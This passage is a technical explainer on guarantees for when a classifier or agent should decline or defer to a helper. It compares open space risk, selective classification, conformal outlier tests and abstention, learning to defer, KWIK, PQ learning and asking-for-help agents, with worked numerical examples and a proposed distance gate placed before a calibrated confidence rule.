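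The same arrangement would suit a bank's chat assistant that routes messages to one of 20 services, each with a few hundred example messages. If a message about a dead relative's estate resembled none of these examples, it would go to a member of staff. Near unknowns would still be hard to catch. If "explain a charge" is on the list but "dispute a charge" isn't, the assistant will probably treat most disputes as requests for explanations.

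Keeping a specialised assistant on its subject is easier. Ganguly and colleagues tested detectors using mathematics problems and solutions as the known data and texts on philosophy, literature or cooking as the unknown. Nearly every detector worked extremely well, including some that had failed badly on toxic text.

The poor transfer from TriviaQA to PopQA and NQ-Open suggests another use for a distance check. A confidence threshold may not work on questions unlike those used to calibrate it. The check could compare a new question with the calibration questions, which are few and available, unlike the model's training data. If the new question is too different, the system could decline or defer instead of applying its usual threshold. A large distance would only show that the calibration might no longer apply; the answer could still be right.

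The idea fits sensor readings best. Suppose an agent runs a heating plant using temperature, pressure and flow. The plant's records supply the known points, and an engineer can choose sensible units. With only three dimensions, volume is informative again. If the agent accepts readings up to 10% beyond the radius of the recorded ones, 25% of the accepted volume is open space, a margin that a designer can weigh. A combination of readings far outside the records would make the agent stop and call an operator. The check wouldn't stop the agent from opening a valve without permission while every reading was normal.

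## What other guarantees could say when to decline or ask?

A heating plant's operator will want to know how often the agent will be wrong and how often it will call for help. Open space risk doesn't give either number. Several other frameworks give both, but each has its own conditions, and an unknown class often breaks one of them.

### Error rates among the answers

Selective classification uses a threshold on confidence, as Chow's rule does, but it doesn't need the confidence to be an accurate probability. The developer picks a target error rate $r^*$ and a small failure probability $\delta$. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Geifman and El-Yaniv give an algorithm that uses labelled examples to choose a threshold for which

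$$\Pr\big(\text{error rate among answered inputs}\le r^*\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The probability here is over the random draw of the labelled examples. The algorithm finds the threshold by binary search. According to *Trading via Selective Classification* (2021), it assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. Future inputs must also come from that distribution.

Suppose that at some threshold the system answers 1,000 of the labelled examples and gets 60 wrong. The measured error rate is 6%, but the true rate may be higher. To account for this, the developer can use Hoeffding's inequality, which adds a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, where $n$ is the number of answers. With $\delta=0.05$ the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the developer can promise an error rate of at most 9.9% with 95% confidence. If the developer tries 20 thresholds, it is more likely that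 at least one will look better than it is. Dividing $\delta$ by 20 compensates for this and raises the promised rate to 11.5%. *Learn then Test* (2021) uses an exact binomial bound for the same task on ImageNet. Under such a bound, promising an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence requires at least 59 answered examples, even if every answer is correct.

Suppose the system answers 80% of known inputs and 5% of those answers are wrong. After deployment, one input in ten is an airplane, and the system labels half of the airplanes as cats or dogs. It now answers 77% of all inputs and gives wrong answers to 8.6% of all inputs, so 11.2% of its answers are wrong. The developer can't detect this increase from the calibration data because they contain no airplanes.

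### False alarms from ranks

Conformal methods compare a new input's score with the scores of calibration examples that the developer has kept out of training. They assume exchangeability, which means that the order of the examples carries no information. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, apply this to inputs from an unfamiliar source. If $s$ is a score that is lower for stranger inputs and $X_1,\dots,X_n$ are the calibration examples, the conformal p-value of a new input $x$ is

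$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:s(X_i)\le s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

If a new photograph scores higher than two of 99 calibration photographs of cats and dogs and lower than the other 97, its p-value is $(1+2)/100=0.03$. A system that rejects photographs with p-values of 0.05 or less would reject it. If the new photograph shows an ordinary cat or dog and comes from the same source as the calibration photographs, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, assuming no ties. The system rejects the five lowest ranks, so its false alarm rate is 5%. This holds for any scoring method and any number of dimensions.

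The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. Bates and colleagues object that a developer has only one. With 99 calibration scores, about 44% of calibration sets give an actual false alarm rate above 5%, and about 5% give a rate above 9%. Bates and colleagues construct adjusted p-values that are valid for the developer's own calibration set with probability at least $1-\delta$, though these sometimes detect fewer outliers.

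Bates and colleagues also consider the work of following up each alarm. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are unknown, a detector that catches 80 of them with a 5% false alarm rate also sends a person 495 ordinary inputs, which make up 86% of the inputs it flags. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses at once, instead limits the expected share of ordinary inputs among those flagged. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure stays valid on average even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration set. Other standard methods don't stay valid under this dependence. For example, Fisher's combination test, which tests whether a batch contains any outliers at all, can have a false alarm rate of 20.5% instead of 5% when the batch is three times as large as the calibration set.

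None of this limits the number of unknown inputs that the system accepts. A detector that assigned scores at random would satisfy the guarantee while rejecting 5% of cats and 5% of airplanes. By contrast, open space risk restricts where the system accepts inputs but doesn't limit how many known inputs it rejects. *ConfHit* (2026) notes that there are also conformal methods for shifted data. These generally reweight the calibration examples to match the new inputs, which can't work for a class with no calibration examples.

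*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) allows for new classes by using Good-Turing estimation. Under exchangeability, the next label is as likely to be the only one of its kind as any earlier label was. If 20 of 1,000 labels appear exactly once, the chance that the next label is new is therefore about 2%. The method tests whether an input's label is new and gives a set of possible labels. Its chance of error is at most the sum of three allowances, one for the set and two for the tests. This suits a survey in which rare species keep turning up. It would not help the cat-dog classifier, because its developer picked both classes by hand. Neither label appears only once, so the estimated chance of a new class would be close to zero even if many of the next inputs were airplanes.

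### Conformal abstention for language models

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) has a language model write several answers to a question and judge how similar they are. Agreement raises the confidence score, and the system abstains if the score is below a threshold. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) describes how conformal risk control sets such a threshold so that the rate of wrong answers stays below a limit $\alpha$. If the system would release $W$ wrong answers to $n$ calibration questions, the method takes the lowest threshold at which

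$$\frac{W+1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

With 99 questions and a limit of 5%, it can release at most four wrong answers.

The limit applies to the share of all questions that get a wrong answer. Terven and colleagues point out that this differs from the error rate among released answers. A system that answers only 10% of questions meets a 5% limit even if half of its answers are wrong.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) instead controls the error rate among the answers a model releases. The method measures how much ten sampled answers disagree in meaning, computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each disagreement threshold, and keeps the loosest threshold whose bound is within the target. With a 5% target on TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-14B answered 62% of questions, and 4.0% of those answers were wrong. With a 10%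 target, it answered almost every question, because its error rate without abstention was already 8.8%.

Dong and Shinnou's theorem doesn't cover their algorithm as published. The theorem requires a list of $K$ thresholds fixed in advance, with each bound computed at failure probability $\delta/K$, but the algorithm tries every calibration score as a threshold and computes each bound at $\delta$. They justify this by fixed-sequence testing, which avoids dividing $\delta$ by testing thresholds in a set order. But fixed-sequence testing has to stop at the first failure, and their algorithm continues and keeps the last threshold that passes. If it did stop, it would return nothing, because its first threshold typically accepts a single answer, which isn't enough to establish a low error rate.

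One set of results may reflect this. The exact bound at a 5% target gave a threshold in only 14 of 100 random splits of the data for the model Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. The error rate in those 14 splits averaged 5.5%, above the target. Fourteen splits are too few to prove much, and most of the other results are within their targets.

A corrected procedure would still assume exchangeability. All the tests split one dataset at random, which makes the assumption true by construction. If users began asking questions with false premises and the calibration set had none, the guaranteed rate would no longer apply.

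### Comparing the system with its helper

The guarantees so far treat declining as the end of the matter. Madras and colleagues introduced learning to defer, in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), for systems that pass difficult decisions to someone else. Mozannar and Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), treat it as classification with unequal costs, where "defer" is one more label. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives the price of choosing that label as a cost $a$ if the expert is wrong plus a fixed fee $b$. If a wrong answer from the system costs 1, the best rule is to defer when

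$$a\,e(x)+b<m(x),$$

where $e(x)$ and $m(x)$ are the chances that the expert and the system are wrong about input $x$.

A developer can't train a network directly on this rule because errors jump between 0 and 1. Mozannar and Sontag therefore propose a smooth replacement loss and prove that it is consistent, meaning minimising it leads to the best rule given enough data and a flexible enough network. They also bound how far performance on new data can differ from performance on the training sample. The training data must include the expert's decisions as well as the true labels.

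Suppose a wrong label costs $10, whoever gives it, and asking a vet costs $2:

| Input | Distance from training data | System's error chance and cost | Vet's error chance and cost, with fee | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred animal where cats and dogs overlap | Small | 40%, $4.00 | 5%, $2.50 | Defer |
| Cat in a thermal image | Large | 15%, $1.50 | 25%, $4.50 | Answer |

A distance rule would get both cases wrong. It would have the system answer the first, because the system has seen many such animals, and defer the second to the vet, who does worse than the system because vets rarely work with thermal images. Distance measures only how unusual the input is for the system, so the rule doesn't take into account how well the vet would do.

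But the developer has to know those error chances, and they are hardest to learn for unfamiliar inputs. Training a deferral rule only on ordinary photographs provides no evidence about thermal images or airplanes. For an airplane, deferring would cost $2 and answering $10, provided the vet is allowed to say "neither". Adding "defer" to the list of labels doesn't ensure that the network will output it for an airplane. The formal results also assume one fixed expert, so a new vet or a tired one can make the learned comparison wrong.

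### Knowing what follows from the data

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets a stricter standard, called KWIK. A learner receives one input at a time, and an opponent may choose the inputs. For each input, the learner must either predict to within $\epsilon$ of the truth or say "I don't know", after which it sees the answer, possibly with noise. The run fails if any prediction is inaccurate, and the probability of this must be at most $\delta$. The number of times the learner says "I don't know" must also stay below a fixed limit. According to *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017), if the learner always sees the answer afterwards, this amounts to an infinite penalty for errors and a finite one for abstaining.

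In one example, a learner predicts the cost of crossing an edge in a network. Each edge has three features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. If the learner has seen that an edge with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with (1, 0, 0) costs 1, it can work out by subtraction that an edge with (0, 1, 1) costs 2, although it has never seen one.

The same reasoning shows that closeness to the examples doesn't determine whether an edge's cost is known. A distance rule would decline an edge at (100, 0, 0), which is very far from both examples, even though its cost must be 100. The rule would answer for an edge at (1, 1, 0.9), which is only 0.1 away from one example, even though its cost is unknown because no combination of the two examples gives (1, 1, 0.9).

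If there are finitely many possible rules and the answers are free of noise, the learner can keep a list of every rule that fits the data so far and answer only when they all agree. Li, Littman and Walsh imagine a bar where one patron starts fights and another prevents them. With ten patrons there are 90 possible pairs, and the learner eliminates at least one each time it says "I don't know", so it says this at most 89 times. A learner that instead memorised the outcome for every group of patrons could say it 1,024 times.

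For other problems, a learner that must be certain can need a very large number of examples. Suppose a rule requires several yes-or-no features to hold at once. With 20 features, a learner that may guess makes at most 21 mistakes. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) shows that a learner that must be certain may need $2^{20}-1$ examples, over a million.

KWIK also assumes that the true rule is in the family of rules the learner considers. If every rule in the family outputs either "cat" or "dog", they may all label an airplane "cat", and the learner will output that label instead of declining. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) relaxes the framework for cases where no rule in the family is exactly right.

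### Learning from unlabelled test inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows new inputs to come from any source. The learner has labelled examples from a distribution $P$ and unlabelled examples from $Q$, the distribution of inputs it will face. It produces a classifier and a region in which to use it, and rejects inputs outside that region. PQ learning requires the sum of two rates to be small with high probability: the share of all inputs from $Q$ that the learner accepts and labels wrongly, and the share of inputs from $P$ that it rejects. The rejection rate on $Q$ can't have a fixed limit, because if $P$ and $Q$ have nothing in common, the learner may have to reject every input from $Q$.

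Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier $h$ on the labelled examples.
2. Look for another classifier in the same family that agrees with $h$ on the training data but disagrees with it on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the new inputs.
3. Reject every point where the two disagree, then repeat until no such classifier remains.

The true labelling rule is in the family and agrees with $h$ on the training data. If $h$ were still wrong on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the new inputs, the true rule would therefore be a candidate in step 2, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejectron never rejects a training example, so if the family is simple enough, it will reject few other inputs from $P$. Each round rejects more than a share $\epsilon$ of the new inputs, so there are fewer than $1/\epsilon$ rounds.

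With a million labelled and a million unlabelled examples and a family of VC dimension 10, the theorem guarantees at most 6.8% errors on $Q$ and 3.4% rejections on $P$, with 95% confidence. The bound shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the sample size, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. For a large neural network, whose VC dimension may be in the millions, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything at realistic sample sizes.

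Suppose the training dogs are around −3 on a line and the cats around +3, and every classifier in the family labels inputs above a single cut-off "cat" and those below it "dog". If many of the new inputs are at +1, a cut-off at 0 and one at +2 both fit the training data but label those inputs differently, so Rejectron rejects that region. If a new input is an airplane at +10, every cut-off that fits the training data labels it "cat", and so does Rejectron. The theorem still holds, because it assumes that the same rule in the family labels every training and new input correctly, and no rule in this family labels an airplane correctly.

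The developer can avoid this by having the classifier label inputs "known" or "unknown". All the training examples are then labelled "known", which Goldwasser and colleagues mention as a form of anomaly detection. If the family consists of intervals, one that ends at +4 and one that ends at +11 both fit the training data but disagree about +10, so the algorithm rejects a large enough group of airplanes there. The theorems of Fang and colleagues don't rule this out, because they concern learners that see only known inputs, while this one also uses unlabelled examples. In an experiment with handwritten letters, the classifier was trained on lower-case letters and then tested on a mixture of lower-case letters and capitals. A variant of the algorithm kept accuracy high and rejected mostly capitals.

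The unlabelled examples also protect against a simple attack. If someone finds one input that a fixed rule accepts and gets wrong, they can submit it repeatedly until nearly every answer is an error. No rule chosen in advance can prevent this, including one with zero open space risk. Rejectron can respond because the repeated input makes up a large share of the new data.

Later work relaxes some of the conditions. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) also trains a classifier first and then uses unlabelled inputs from both sources to choose which inputs it should classify. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends the approach to an agent that imitates demonstrations and must decide when to stop because its surroundings no longer respond as they did in training.

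### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

An agent that acts in the world can make errors it can't undo. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't learn which is which by experimenting. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives the agent a mentor who, when asked, shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe at every step. The goal is for this chance to approach the mentor's as the number of steps grows, while the share of steps on which the agent asks falls toward zero.

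To decide when to ask, the agent relies on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues name local generalization. If $\mu(x,y)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action $y$ in situation $x$, and $\pi(x)$ is the mentor's action there, then

$$|\mu(x,\pi(x))-\mu(x,\pi(x'))|\le L\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

So copying what the mentor did in a similar situation adds little risk. Suppose the situations are spots on X-rays and $L$ is 0.05 per millimetre. Using the mentor's decision about a 3 mm spot for a 3.1 mm spot then adds at most 0.005 to the chance of catastrophe. Using it for an 8 mm spot could add as much as 0.25, so it would be better to ask.

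Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe the algorithm in a general form:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The agent finds the most similar past situation in which it asked because it was unfamiliar and the mentor chose that same action.
3. If the distance to it exceeds $\epsilon$, the agent asks the mentor, follows the advice and stores the case.
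4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. By local generalization, this adds at most $L\epsilon$ to the chance of catastrophe.

For each action, the situations where safety doesn't require the agent to ask before acting form a union of balls around stored examples. Bendale and Boult's definition of open space implies the same kind of acceptance region, with classes instead of actions. Of these frameworks, this one comes closest to deriving deferral from distance, and local generalization links distance to harm, which open space risk does not do.

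Distance isn't enough by itself even here. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps is nearly certain to cause catastrophe in the worst case. For example, the interval from 0 to 1 could be divided into 10,000 sections, each with its own safe action. With $L=1$, a wrong action adds only 0.000025 to the chance of catastrophe on average. But an agent that has asked in only a few hundred sections guesses wrong about half the time. Over a million steps, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million, compared with 1 for the mentor.

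The positive theorem therefore adds assumptions. One version requires the mentor's policy to come from a family with finite VC dimension. It also caps the density of situations, with a bound like the $M$ used to convert accepted volume into a chance of error. A second version allows any sequence of situations but restricts the family further.

The dimension of the space matters here as well. In the 2025 version, apart from constants and logarithms, the bounds on the added risk and on the share of steps with a question both shrink as

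$$T^{-1/(2n+2)}$$

over $T$ steps in $n$ dimensions. After a million steps, this factor is 0.10 in two dimensions, 0.72 in 20 and 0.998 in 4,096. Halving it takes 64 times as many steps in two dimensions and about four trillion times as many in 20.

According to Plaut and colleagues, the agent needs only the distance to the nearest relevant case, not $L$ or how the space represents situations. They suggest that an existing detector of unfamiliar inputs could approximate this distance. But local generalization has to hold for the distance that the detector measures. In their example, cancer risk jumps for any spot larger than 3 mm, so 3 mm and 3.1 mm are not similar in the relevant sense. The agent about to press "Place order" has the same problem if its representation of the checkout page leaves out whether the user has approved the purchase. Two situations can then be at distance zero and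 call for different actions.

The theorem also guarantees only that the agent will be nearly as safe as its mentor, which is a weak guarantee if the mentor is careless. The 2025 paper extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in environments with irreversible actions, and it again measures the agent against the mentor.

### The frameworks side by side

| Framework | What it bounds | Main assumptions | Data needed | Behaviour on an unknown class | Account of the helper |
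|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open space risk | Accepted volume far from training data | Distance in the feature space is meaningful | Known examples | Rejects far inputs, may accept near ones | None |
| Selective classification | Error rate among answers | Calibration and future inputs share a source | Labelled known examples | Guarantee fails | None |
| Conformal outlier test | Share of known inputs rejected | Calibration and future known inputs are exchangeable | Known examples kept out of training | False alarm limit holds, no limit on misses | None |
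| Conformal abstention | Share of all questions that get a wrong answer | Calibration and future questions are exchangeable | Questions with graded answers | Guarantee fails | None |
| Learning to defer | Expected cost of system and expert together | Same source and same expert | True labels and the expert's decisions | No evidence for the comparison | Expert's error chance on each input, plus a fee |
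| KWIK | Chance of any wrong prediction, number of "I don't know" replies | True rule is in a known family | Answer after each "I don't know" | May be certain and wrong | Supplies correct answers, possibly with noise |
| PQ learning | Errors on new inputs plus rejections on old ones | One unchanging rule from a simple family | Labelled old inputs, unlabelled new ones | Works if the rule separates known from unknown | None |
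| Asking for help | Added chance of catastrophe, share of steps with a question | Local generalization and a learnable mentor policy | Mentor's actions when asked | Asks if no similar case supports the action | Mentor is the standard of safety |

### A distance gate before a calibrated rule

A distance check and a confidence threshold fail on different inputs, so a developer could use both. The system would work like this:

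1. A gate measures how far a new input is from the training data and stops it if the distance is too large.
2. A calibrated rule examines the inputs that pass and answers only when confidence is above a threshold.
3. For every input that either step stops, the system defers if a helper is likely to do better at an acceptable price, and otherwise declines.

The limit on accepted volume still holds, because the calibrated rule can only remove points from the region that the gate accepts. If the gate alone accepts no open space, neither does the whole system. But the open space ratio can get worse. In the earlier example with discs of radius 1 and 2, the gate alone has a ratio of 0.75. If the rule then declines half of the inner disc because cats and dogs overlap there, the accepted open space stays the same and the ratio rises to 0.86.

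A conformal limit on the gate's false alarms also still holds, but it covers only the gate. If the gate stops 5% of known inputs and the rule declines 20% of the rest, the system leaves 24% of known inputs unanswered.

Adding a gate can raise the error rate among answers to known inputs. Suppose a rule calibrated without the gate answers 800 of 1,000 inputs and gets 40 wrong, a rate of 5%. If the gate then stops 50 inputs that the rule would have answered correctly, 40 of the remaining 750 answers are wrong, or 5.3%. Developers can avoid this by finalizing the gate first, then calibrating the rule on fresh examples that have passed it. Conformal abstention doesn't have this problem, because it limits wrong answers as a share of all inputs and a gate can't increase their number.

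No guarantee about known inputs limits the errors on unknown ones. In the earlier case, where one input in ten was an airplane, the error rate among answers was 11.2%. Adding a gate that stops 5% of known inputs and cuts the share of airplanes that get an answer from 50% to 10% lowers the error rate to 6.4%. If the unknown inputs are lynxes that all pass the gate, the rate instead rises from 11.2% to 11.5%, because the gate removes 5% of the answers to known inputs, most of them correct, but none of the wrong answers to lynxes.

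An assumption about unknown inputs can fix this problem. If every unknown input is more than $\tau$ from every known one, as in the theorem of Garov and Chaudhuri, a gate that accepts only points within $\tau$ of a training example stops all unknown inputs. The error bound for known inputs then covers every answer the system gives, whatever the share of unknown inputs. But the gate has only one radius. If a developer sets it to $\tau$, they have to accept the resulting false alarm rate. If they set it for a 5% false alarm rate instead, they lose the protection if that radius is larger than $\tau$. In the example with 4,096 independent features, if $\tau$ were 85, a gate set to $\tau$ would stop almost every new cat, and the system would answer hardly anything.

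Another option is the method of Liu and colleagues, which can use an unlabelled sample of real inputs to estimate how many unknown inputs the gate misses. The estimate holds only while future unknown inputs resemble those in the sample.

The helper comparison in step 3 has the weakest support, because the gate stops the inputs for which the developer has the least evidence about the system or the helper. In the thermal image case, the gate would send the cat to the vet at an expected cost of $4.50, when the system's own answer would have cost $1.50. The developer could gradually gather that evidence by recording each deferred input's true label, the helper's decision and the answer the system would have given. The developer could also add the newly labelled inputs to the gate's stored examples, as Plaut and colleagues' agent does, so that similar inputs pass next time. Each addition changes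 which inputs reach the calibrated rule, so the developer would need to recalibrate the rule on a fresh random sample of inputs that pass the new gate. The deferred cases can't serve as that sample, because the system selected them for being strange or doubtful.
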